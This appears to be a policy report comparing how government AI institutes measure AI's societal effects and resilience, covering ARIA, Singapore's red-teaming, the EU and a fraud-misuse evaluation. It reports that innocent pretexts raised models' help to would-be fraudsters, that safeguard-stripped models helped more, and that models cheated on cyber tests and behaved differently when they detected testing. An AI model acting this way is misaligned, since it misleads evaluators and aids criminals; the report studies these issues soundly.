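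The UK has used exercises to prepare for other emergencies. Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan* reproduces a House of Lords debate about Exercise Pegasus, which rehearses a pandemic response. One speaker said that preparations before Covid-19 had focused on the wrong kind of pandemic and asked which kinds the new exercise would cover. The speaker also asked whether Parliament could see a list of the kinds the country had prepared for.

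The same problem could arise with AI. A government might practise for a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank, then face an AI agent that operates in several countries and that nobody directed to cause harm. The bank attack calls for a police investigation. With the agent, officials might first have to find out which company's model it uses and who can switch it off. Doing well in an exercise on one case would be weak evidence that the government could handle the other, so it would need to vary its scenarios and publish which ones it had tried.

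Narayan's October statement did not announce an exercise for incidents involving agents. If the government holds one, it could publish how long each stage of the response took and which problems it later fixed, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Repeating the exercise a year later with a different scenario would show whether the response had improved or staff had just learned the first scenario.

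Outside opinion of the UK's readiness was poor in November 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, reported on a survey in which MPs warned that the country was unprepared for future threats, after a Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses. It expected AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency is in a better position to judge than most MPs, but neither the survey nor the warning measures how well the country would respond.

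In a debate published by Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords suggested an independent body to check the government's progress on national preparedness. It would resemble the Climate Change Committee, which assesses the government's climate policies, and there would be annual reports to Parliament. The proposal concerned preparedness in general, but the body could also cover AI incidents. It could publish the results of exercises that went badly, which ministers have little incentive to do.

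## What institutes in other countries measure

Most government AI institutes outside the UK mainly publish tests of AI models and advice on testing. When governments measure AI's effects on people, another agency, such as a statistics office or an employment department, often does the work. The United States, Singapore and the European Union have published the most relevant work.

### The US centre and its security mandate

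The main US body for testing frontier AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The name changed because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general.

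NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also checks rival countries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence over users, and assesses how widely people adopt them. The mandate does not mention emotional dependence, jobs, skills or the ability of public services to cope.

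The centre comes closest to measuring society when it tracks the adoption of foreign AI. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it reported that their downloads from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Like Stein's download counts, this figure measures exposure but does not show who uses the models or for what.

The centre's other work is about models. In October 2026 the company Scale AI, in partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

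By then the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress had begun asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. The centre had no permanent director and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. That would leave little money for large surveys or long trials, even if the centre wanted to study society.

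### How ARIA tests AI with people

NIST's other relevant programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), studies what happens when people use an AI application. Its main terms are "risk" and "impact", and it counts good effects as well as bad ones. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that a harmful output is only the first step, and that researchers also need to know whether anyone sees it, how they understand it, whether they act on it and what happens then.

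ARIA tests each application at three levels. The pilot's meal-planning application shows how they differ.

1. **Model testing** checks whether the application can do what its developer claims. An engineer sends it a fixed list of prompts. The first asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and later ones add a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a budget of $50.
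2. **Red teaming** looks for ways to make the application fail. People try to get it to recommend a recipe containing something the user can't eat, or to refuse a reasonable request for food information.
3. **Field testing** looks at ordinary use. People plan a meal they might want, with their own dietary needs, and chat for as long as they like. They then fill in a questionnaire.

After the tests, trained annotators read the conversations and label problems, such as out-of-date information or a broken guardrail. A guardrail is a rule about what the application may tell the user. An application can break one by withholding permitted information as well as by giving out prohibited information, so a developer cannot get a good score with an application that refuses everything.

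Finally, NIST converts the labels and questionnaire answers to scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and combines them in what it calls a measurement tree. The overall score is at the top, the scores for the three levels are below it, and the individual answers are at the bottom. Readers can trace a bad overall score down to the questions that caused it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said that a single number is "often insufficient" for systems this complex.

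### What the ARIA pilot found

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were deliberately harmless substitutes for more serious ones. An application that had to discuss a television series without spoilers represented systems that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented risks from personalisation, and a travel planner represented AI that confidently states falsehoods.

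To find red teamers, NIST worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, which opened an online qualifying round to any US resident aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. The paper argues that companies' own testers are often too similar to one another and tend to look for the harms the developer already has in mind.

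*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

| | Travel planner | TV information | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall risk | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

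An application's overall score is the worst of its scores at the three levels, and each application did worst at a different level. With model testing alone, the TV application would have scored 2.29, but the people who used it normally were much less satisfied. This somewhat supports ARIA's basic idea that tests with people reveal things that a list of prompts does not.

The meal planner, by contrast, scored poorly on the fixed prompts but fairly well with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators spotted, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble what people ask. If users missed an ingredient that could make a guest ill, their satisfaction is a warning sign, but if the prompts were unrealistic, the application may be safer than its overall score suggests. The high scores also came from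 small samples.

Users of the TV application may have missed problems too. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, which gave that question a risk score of 0, but annotators scored broken guardrails in the same sessions at 3.26. Someone who hasn't seen a series can't always tell that a chatbot has given away the ending. Surveys about misinformation have the same problem, because people can't report a falsehood they believed.

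The scores also depend on how NIST combined the answers, and as with Australia's hospital beds and infant deaths, a reasonable change in method makes a noticeable difference. For the TV application, the five questions that counted from the field testers' questionnaire scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. NIST used the median, 5.00. If it had used the average, 3.33, the field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.46 and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

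The three applications scored almost the same on some labels. In field testing, they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for irrelevant information, although they used different models for different tasks. Only 65 of the pilot's 1,582 annotations were about the quality of content, so there may have been too little data to distinguish between the applications.

Judging whether an application had broken a guardrail was also difficult. NIST (2025) reports that before a calibration step, the annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The calibrated results contain 49 yes and 218 no answers, so the share of violations among definite answers fell from 29% to 18%. Neither percentage estimates how often the applications fail in everyday use, because some testers were trying to make them fail.

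Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models. Each model did a different task, and the scores have no margins of error.

### What ARIA leaves out

In the field-testing questionnaire, people say whether they trust the application, whether they can rely on it, and how likely they are to cook the meal or take the trip it recommended. NIST left these answers out of the example scores, which cover only whether the applications did their job properly. In a future round, NIST could compare the answers with the annotators' labels to find out whether people intend to act on advice that contains serious errors. This would come closer to measuring overreliance than the published scores do.

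Even then, ARIA would cover only single sessions with individual users. Schwartz and colleagues chose to start with risks that researchers can observe directly while people use AI, and mention effects on the workforce only as a possible later extension. ARIA can't detect emotional dependence that builds over months, or a hospital losing the ability to work without AI.

NIST does not certify applications under ARIA or set a passing score. Its 2026 publications are mainly meant to help other organisations run their own evaluations. In August it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing tests of an AI system's real-world impact. It also lists a planning manual for "ARIA-style" evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. A hospital could use either to test a chatbot with its own patients. But if every organisation chooses its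 own tasks and questions, the results won't show how resilient the country is as a whole.

Another NIST programme, announced in July 2026, will compare how well models perform, starting with models for quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

### Singapore's tests across languages

Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms, also runs tests. The usual terms in Singapore are "trust" and "safety".

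The published work most relevant to society is a red-teaming challenge that IMDA and Humane Intelligence held in late 2024. It tested language models for cultural bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages, partly in person and partly online. Kennedy and colleagues, who include an IMDA employee, describe it as the first multilingual and multicultural exercise of its kind to focus on the region.

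The indicator is a harmful or biased response, but what counts as one depends on the country. A tester in California might see nothing wrong with a joke about a surname or region that would be an obvious ethnic insult in Malaysia. A model might also refuse to repeat a stereotype in English but agree with it in Thai. Local testers can catch such failures, which a translated English test may miss.

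The exercise still tested models, so it could show that a chatbot gives biased answers, but not how many people receive them or whether an employer who uses the chatbot rejects more applicants from a minority. IMDA used the results to identify areas for further work and help build new benchmarks, which developers can run without recruiting people each time.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also influenced what researchers elsewhere think they should study. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of AI researchers from universities, companies and governments. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), divides research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment, and includes societal resilience in the last group.

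Under that heading, the consensus calls for research on strengthening economic, security and other institutions so they can withstand disruption from AI. It also calls for research on how institutions and norms should adapt as AI systems act more independently, and how organisations can respond quickly to incidents. Most of this concerns what disaster researchers call coping and adaptive capacity, whereas most of AISI's published findings on society concern exposure and effects on individuals.

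The consensus is a list of research priorities. It does not commit any government to measuring anything, and it has no indicators for resilience. A government that accepted all of it would still have to decide what to measure, such as the number of trained incident responders or the time a payment system takes to recover.

### The EU's regulator and its research centre

The European Union divides the work between two parts of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, advises on policy in many fields.

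The AI Office's central term is "systemic risk". The law's definition covers harm from the most capable models that can spread widely and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". That could include almost everything AISI studies. The code of practice published in July 2025 requires developers to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of these, manipulation is the closest to AISI's work on beliefs. Because developers are responsible for the assessments, the resulting evidence is mainly about models and their safeguards.

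In 2024 and 2025, the JRC surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the 27 EU member states about digital tools and automated management. It found that about 30% used AI tools, mostly chatbots. The sample is far larger than those in AISI's surveys of UK adults, and it allows comparisons between countries and occupations. But the 30% figure measures only exposure, since it counts occasional users together with people who can no longer do their job without AI.

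The AI Office and the JRC are both part of the European Commission, so the Commission could in principle combine what developers report about a model with what workers say about using it. AISI has to negotiate with companies for information about their models.

### Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute's guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten aspects for organisations to check in an AI system, including misinformation, fairness and privacy. The guide does not measure how common problems in these areas are in Japan.

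South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The new institute mainly evaluates AI systems and develops safety technology and policy.

Canada's institute, also launched in November 2024, received C$50 million over five years. Much of its research goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds outside academics, as AISI's grants do. One CIFAR project develops tools to protect courts from AI-generated evidence. It directly concerns an institution's capacity but does not measure how ready courts are.

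In November 2025, Australia announced an institute to monitor and test new AI capabilities and advise regulators. The country's employment department, not the institute, runs the framework for monitoring AI's effects on jobs.

### What the international network has agreed

The members of a network of institutes that began in November 2024 include Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. One of the network's original priorities was the risk from AI-generated content such as fake images and recordings, which affect how the public judges information.

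After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. NIST (2026) reported that the meeting covered automated evaluations and that the preliminary agreement reflected many of the US centre's efforts.

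After the meeting, AISI published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the members later published joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance covers automated evaluation of large language models, in which software sends a model tasks and records or grades its answers. It starts with how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose suitable tests.

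The members have agreed on how to test models, but the guidance contains no common measure of societal resilience. AISI links the network's work to society by arguing that people need to understand AI systems to trust and adopt them, and that evaluation must spread as AI does. But better model tests would not measure whether people trust a model too much.

Automated tests are a sensible place for ten members to begin, because a model behaves in much the same way in any country and one member can repeat another's work. Each member would have to collect its own evidence about society, because hospitals, welfare systems and voters differ between countries.

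### Why the institutes differ

The table compares the main programmes by what they observe. Several indicators describe an AI system's output rather than the people who receive it.

| Body | Main term | Indicator | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Societal resilience | Use of AI for emotional support, changes in belief, public agent tools | Surveys, trials, online data |
| US centre (CAISSI) | National security | Dangerous capabilities, adoption of foreign models | Model tests, download counts |
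| NIST's ARIA | Risk and impact | Broken guardrails, users' ratings of an application | Scripted prompts, red teaming, field tests |
| Singapore's IMDA | Trust and safety | Culturally biased answers | Red teaming in nine languages |
| EU AI Office | Systemic risk | Developers' assessments of specified risks | Supervision under the AI Act |
| EU JRC | Effects on work | Share of workers using AI | Survey of workers |
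| Japan's institute | Safety | Ten aspects of an AI system | Guidance for evaluators |

Much of the difference comes from the institutes' mandates. Governments created most of these institutes to find out what new models could do, and hired people who could test them. Those governments already had statistics offices and employment departments to study work. It is reasonable to leave that subject to specialists, and a government may be studying jobs even if its AI institute is not. But the people who know what the next model can do may never speak to the people who design the labour survey. Millions of workers may be using AI agents before a national survey includes a question about them.

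Legal powers over developers are of limited use for measuring resilience. The AI Office has the strongest such powers, but they are most useful for obtaining evidence about models. To find out whether a power company could operate without AI, it would need information from the company itself, and collecting that is usually an energy regulator's job. The US centre and AISI rely on voluntary agreements, so a developer can legally refuse to share usage data with them.

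Politics influences which risks an institute can study openly. The US centre has instructions to defend American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A finding that popular American chatbots made users dependent could strengthen the case for such regulation, while a finding that Chinese models were insecure would not. The UK made a similar choice when it told its institute not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. Singapore has four official languages and relies heavily on models built abroad, so it has practical reasons to test for cultural bias that a larger AI-producing country may overlook.

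These bodies probably chose their methods based on the data they could get. None of them has published results from companies' records of how a whole population uses chatbots. Instead, ARIA and IMDA recruit people and watch them use AI, the JRC asks workers about it, and the US centre counts downloads.

The programmes ask different questions, so nobody can yet say whether people in Japan depend on AI more than people in Canada do. The network could begin to change this cheaply if each member asked a representative sample the same few questions in the same month, such as how often people use AI for emotional support and whether they could do their job without it. The results would be more comparable than any that exist now, but the members would have to agree on the exact wording first, as the two British surveys of emotional support showed.

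## How these measures differ from tests of models

Researchers can study AI-assisted fraud by prompting a model to write a scam, or by asking banks how much their customers lost. A government could get reassuring results from one method and worrying results from the other. Tests of models and measures of society differ in five main ways.

| | Test of a model | Measure of society |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | What a model can do or tends to do | How people and institutions use AI, how it affects them and how they respond |
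| When they can measure it | Before or after release | After release for use and harm, at any time for preparedness |
| How they establish cause | Change one condition and run the test again | Randomise people where possible, otherwise compare groups, places or periods |
| Who holds the data | The developer controls access to the model, and the tester has the results | Banks, hospitals, employers, police and AI companies each hold a part |
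| How fast a result goes out of date | Often within months | From months for AI use to years for hospital beds |

Some studies fit partly in both columns. In AISI's persuasion experiments, for example, the researchers varied the model but measured changes in people's opinions.

Testers can sometimes examine a model before its public release. Their results may not describe the released product exactly, because the early version can have different safeguards, as AISI notes, and companies can update a model later. Surveys of a model's users have to wait until people are using it. But a government can measure how long a hospital takes to recover from a cyberattack before the models that criminals will use in future attacks have been built.

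Cause is easier to establish in a test of a model than in a measure of society. If a tester words the same request in two ways and the answers consistently differ, the wording caused the difference. Randomised trials can show similar effects in people, but only for the participants and only during the trial. If fraud losses across the country rise in the year after a model's release, the reason might be the model, a recession or more victims coming forward.

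Data on fraud are scattered. An AI company may have a record of someone asking for a scam message but not know whether they sent it. The victim's bank can see the payment but not which model, if any, wrote the message. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. Model testers have a similar problem, since no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to provide a model before release.

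Developers also hold information that outsiders can't reproduce. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The outsiders studied bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could report reliably on matters such as the origin of training data and the work of content moderators. Developers said in interviews that they gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell a product or comply with a rule.

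Results from model tests go out of date quickly. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later the best models completed 50%. Results can also change without a new model. AISI found in 2026 that agents' measured ability depends on how much computing power testers let them use. Findings about safeguards also go out of date as similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Some measures of resilience, such as the number of hospital beds in a country, hardly change over a few months, but a survey of chatbot use can go out of date as fast as a model test.

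### The context gap

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. They found few that studied people using AI or AI's effects on wider systems, and called this shortage the context gap.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023) divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test might count how often a model gets facts wrong. A study of human interaction would examine who believes the false answers and whether labelling them as AI-written affects that. A study of systemic impact would look for changes in public knowledge or trust in the media, which also depend on fact-checkers and other institutions. Researchers can work on all three layers at once.

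The argument draws on safety engineering. Engineers used to check each component separately and treat the combined results as proof that the whole system was safe. This works badly when people and software interact in many ways, because an accident can happen even though every component works. Suppose an AI system gives the right dose of a drug in milligrams and a tired nurse reads it as millilitres. The patient would be hurt even though the model would pass an accuracy test. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient".

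*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published in English between 2018 and 2023 and found the same gap. Fewer than 6% of these took account of how people interact with AI, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The gap was smaller for some subjects, such as AI's effects on the economy and the environment.

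Convenience is probably part of the reason, since anyone with an account can send prompts to a commercial model, while studying a hospital requires its cooperation. Rauh and colleagues also note that companies mainly publish capability results when they announce new models. They warn that, without context, researchers can measure only the problems they have already anticipated.

Most progress since 2023 has been in measuring how people interact with AI. AISI has run large trials of persuasion, advice and companionship, and NIST's ARIA programme adds ordinary users to its scripted tests. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* criticises most safety evaluations for judging single replies and so missing harm that develops over a conversation. FRAME, a method described in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), addresses this weakness by following a panel of people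 through repeated tasks to observe how effects build up.

There has been less progress on systemic impact. Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework to narrow the gap at this level, but have tried it on only one country. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left effects on people and society out of their survey of more than 400 sources, because these effects depend on where and how people use a model. That was reasonable for a study of what developers report, but the survey therefore can't show whether the gap at this level has closed.

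Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want evidence gathered after a model's release to improve the tests run before release. For example, monitoring might show that the code a model writes works but that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Testers could then check whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

Medicine already works this way. Reports to a US database helped researchers discover heart inflammation in some people after COVID-19 vaccination. Authorities then issued a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the most affected group.

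### A fraud test that falls in between

AISI's framework for fraud and cybercrime concerns a harm to society, but it tests models. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how much help 14 language models would give a criminal.

Researchers worked with police and policy experts on three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. For each crime, they imagined an offender with few technical skills, a more skilled one, and an organised group. They divided the crimes into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two requests for each stage. Each test was a conversation with 12 requests, unlike AISI's earlier embezzlement test, which used single requests.

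The researchers also wrote two versions of every conversation. In one, the user admitted to planning a crime, and in the other the user gave an innocent reason, such as research for a presentation. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 6 for "actionability", which is how ready the answer is to use in a crime, and for "information access", which is how much it improves on a web search. A score of 1 means the model refused or gave no answer, and 2 means it offered only generic information or the equivalent of a basic search.

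| Share of answers | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 or 2, all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Scored 4 or more, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Scored 4 or more, "uncensored" models | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The uncensored models were two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give criminals limited help unless the criminals make a serious effort to get around safeguards. The results on the second scale are less reassuring than those on the first, since about a third of answers scored 3 or higher, meaning they organised information more efficiently than manual research would.

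Giving an innocent reason raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 points for information access. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher, so safeguards appeared to affect the scores more than ability did.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* attributes almost all of the highest-scoring answers to open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards, but the paper's figures don't fit this well. The two uncensored models made up about one in 15 of the model configurations. If 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for actionability, they would have produced only about a quarter of all the answers that did. Other open-weight models may account for some of the rest.

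The scores also depend on the grader. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI grader's agreement with human experts was 0.72 for actionability, compared with 0.85 among the experts. For information access, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. Nobody ran web searches for comparison, so the experts relied on their own judgement of what a search would find.

The test covers only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. Its requests are fixed in advance, whereas a real criminal would adapt their requests to the model's answers. Most importantly for resilience, nobody received a scam message or lost any money.

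### What it would take to measure victims and losses

The AI Security Institute could start by comparing people who use a model with people who use only a search engine, as it planned to do in its 2025 agenda. Researchers could then send volunteers the messages each group wrote. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing information, deceived 11% of older volunteers. A success rate like this is a closer measure of real harm than a score out of 6, though volunteers may be more or less cautious than the public.

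To measure losses, AISI would need records from banks and police. Mai and colleagues report that romance fraud costs people in the UK £106 million a year and that the average loss from executive impersonation is more than £10,000. These figures don't separate crimes that used AI from those that didn't. Asking victims would help only a little, because most can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a message. Police could instead check a random sample of seized phones and computers for evidence that offenders had used AI.

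Researchers would also need to know how much fraud there was before. In *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the research organisation GovAI examined 27 estimates of worldwide damage from cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Even a large effect of AI would be impossible to detect against a baseline that uncertain. One bank's records of a single type of fraud would be a better baseline.

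Measuring recovery would also require knowing how much money banks stopped or got back, how long this took, and how victims were doing months later. Reimbursement needs to be counted separately, because a bank that repays a customer from its own funds helps the victim but leaves the criminal with the money.

### The same model, different losses

Suppose criminals make 100,000 fraud attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs £2,000. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 1,500 successful frauds instead of 1,000, and the extra loss is 500 × £2,000, or £1 million. How much of that loss remains depends on how the banks respond.

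| | Weaker banks | Stronger banks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss before banks act | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Share that banks stop or recover | 40% | 70% |
| Extra loss that remains | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| Model's test score | Same | Same |

The stronger banks halve the remaining loss without any change to the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) focuses on this kind of improvement, which reduces the harm from an AI ability that is already in use. It divides the measures into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. In the fraud example, a phone company might block scam calls, a bank might delay a suspicious payment, and investigators might recover the money.

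The number of attempts matters too. If the model also makes scams so cheap that criminals make 200,000 attempts, 3,000 will succeed, and the extra loss will be £4 million. Even the stronger banks would then leave £1.2 million, twice as much as the weaker banks did with 100,000 attempts. Under its framework, AISI asks models for advice on reaching more victims, but the scores can't measure how many more attempts criminals would make.

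Bank losses can also mislead researchers who look at them alone. Suppose that before the model's release, fraud would have caused £2 million in losses, but banks stopped or recovered 40% of that, leaving £1.2 million. After the release, the potential losses rise to £3 million, but banks now stop or recover 60%, which again leaves £1.2 million. A minister who saw only the final figure might conclude that the model had no effect, although it raised potential losses by 50%.

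### What each kind of evidence misses

The strongest argument for model tests is that they come early. A developer can usually fix a problem more cheaply before millions of people rely on the product. The tests are also easy to repeat. AISI can give next year's models the same fraud requests and see whether the models help more than this year's did, while a national fraud figure would combine the models' effect with that of everything else that had changed.

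A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, and had earlier seen a few cases in which models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. Testers can also overlook some of the ways people will use a model.

Model tests can also overstate danger. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers have invested heavily in studying abilities that never became practical threats. The three models they tested readily complied with harmful requests but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks. They recommend considering an attack's practical conditions and likely impact along with the model's ability. For example, a criminal who can already buy a working scam kit for £20 may have little use for a model that writes a slightly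 better one.

Measures of society cover what people do with AI, including uses no tester thought of. They can also detect harm too small to notice in any one person. If poor advice from an AI assistant cost each user 50p a month, a trial with 2,000 people would probably miss the loss, but 20 million users would lose £120 million a year. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of creative work becoming more alike because many people use the same few models. No single user would see this, and a test of one conversation couldn't detect it.

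These measures often come too late to prevent the first harm, and they are of little use for predicting what the next model will be able to do. A good record can also be the result of luck. A country where no hospital has suffered an AI-assisted attack may have excellent defences, or criminals may not have tried yet.

### What the published measures record

The table sorts 21 of the main published measures by the part of risk they cover. The hazard category includes tests of what AI systems do and trials of how strongly they affect people. The Australian figures all come from one assessment by Gandhi and colleagues, so those in the same row count as a single measure. The other measures come from government bodies or researchers who work with them.

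| Part of risk | Published measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AISI's tests of fraud assistance, sycophancy and disclosure; its trials of persuasion, political research, personal advice and relationship-seeking AI; NIST's ARIA; Singapore's tests for cultural bias | 9 |
| Exposure | AISI's count of agent tools and its surveys of emotional and political use; the US centre's download counts; surveys of EU workers, UK businesses and UK financial firms | 7 |
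| Vulnerability | AISI's study of CharacterAI outages; Australia's hospital beds, infant deaths and cyberattacks on businesses | 2 |
| Coping capacity | Australia's medical stockpiles, disease surveillance and emergency training | 1 |
| Adaptive capacity | Australian agencies' cyber practices; software weaknesses addressed in the UK government's AI pilots | 2 |

Hazard is the largest group of measures, and exposure accounts for a third of the total. If the hazard measures are excluded because they are tests and trials under controlled conditions, exposure makes up 7 of the remaining 12.

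Some of the sorting is debatable. A persuasion trial measures how powerful a model is, but also how easily people change their minds, which is a form of vulnerability. Moving all four of AISI's trials to vulnerability would leave five measures of hazard, seven of exposure and six of vulnerability. Exposure would then be the largest group, but still not a majority. AISI's productivity pilot, which measured a benefit, and its survey of opinions about human-like AI fit none of the rows.

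Coping and adaptive capacity have only three entries, regardless of how the trials are sorted, and none of them measures recovery. Stockpiles and training are preparations, and addressing a software weakness makes an attack less likely to succeed. AISI's trial of personal advice came closest to measuring recovery, because it found a small difference in wellbeing that soon disappeared. But this was a mild effect that wore off in individuals without help from any hospital, bank or public service.

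The CharacterAI study could have included a simple measure of recovery. AISI tracked posts by the hour, so it could have reported how long the number and tone of posts took to return to normal after the service came back. For fraud, banks could similarly publish the share of stolen money they recover within a day, a week and a month.

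## Whether the evidence can inform release decisions

A developer that has finished a model must decide whether to release it, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It may later have to restrict or withdraw the model. Evidence about society could change any of these decisions, but only if someone has settled in advance which results should lead to which actions. For example, if a survey finds that 60% of hospitals can install an urgent software fix within a week, the developer can't tell whether that is enough without an agreed threshold.

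### From an indicator to a decision

The table pairs each decision with an indicator and a threshold. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from any law or company policy.

| Decision | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model that can attack computer networks | Share of hospitals that restore emergency care within a day in an exercise | Below 90% | Keep the model from the public |
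| When to release it | Share of hospitals that install urgent fixes within a week | Below 80% | Let defenders use it first, and wait |
| To whom | Share of regular users under 18 who have repeatedly tried and failed to stop | Above 5% | Limit companion features to adults |
| With what safeguards | Share of synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders | Below 95% | Refuse more biology requests from users the developer has not vetted |
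| When to restrict or withdraw it | Serious near misses with the same cause | Three in a month | Switch off the feature until the developer has fixed it |

A threshold depends on how much harm a government will accept. Suppose officials expect criminals to use a new model against 200 hospitals in a year, and decide that no more than 20 may go without emergency care for over a day. Then:

Share of hospitals that must recover within a day = 1 − 20/200 = 90%

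If better safeguards cut the expected number of attacks to 100, a share of 80% would be enough. The calculation requires a measure of recovery and a forecast of attacks, which depends partly on tests of the model. The limit of 20 hospitals is a political choice that neither kind of evidence can settle.

Sampling error complicates the rule. If 92 of 100 randomly chosen hospitals in a large country pass the exercise, the share of all hospitals that would pass could plausibly be between about 87% and 97%. A cautious government would require the bottom of that range to be at least 90%, so a result of 92% would not be enough.

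The DNA example shows how a weakness in society can justify stricter safeguards. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. A protocol is of little use to an attacker who can't get the materials. Where suppliers don't check their orders, preventing an attack depends more on the model refusing to help.

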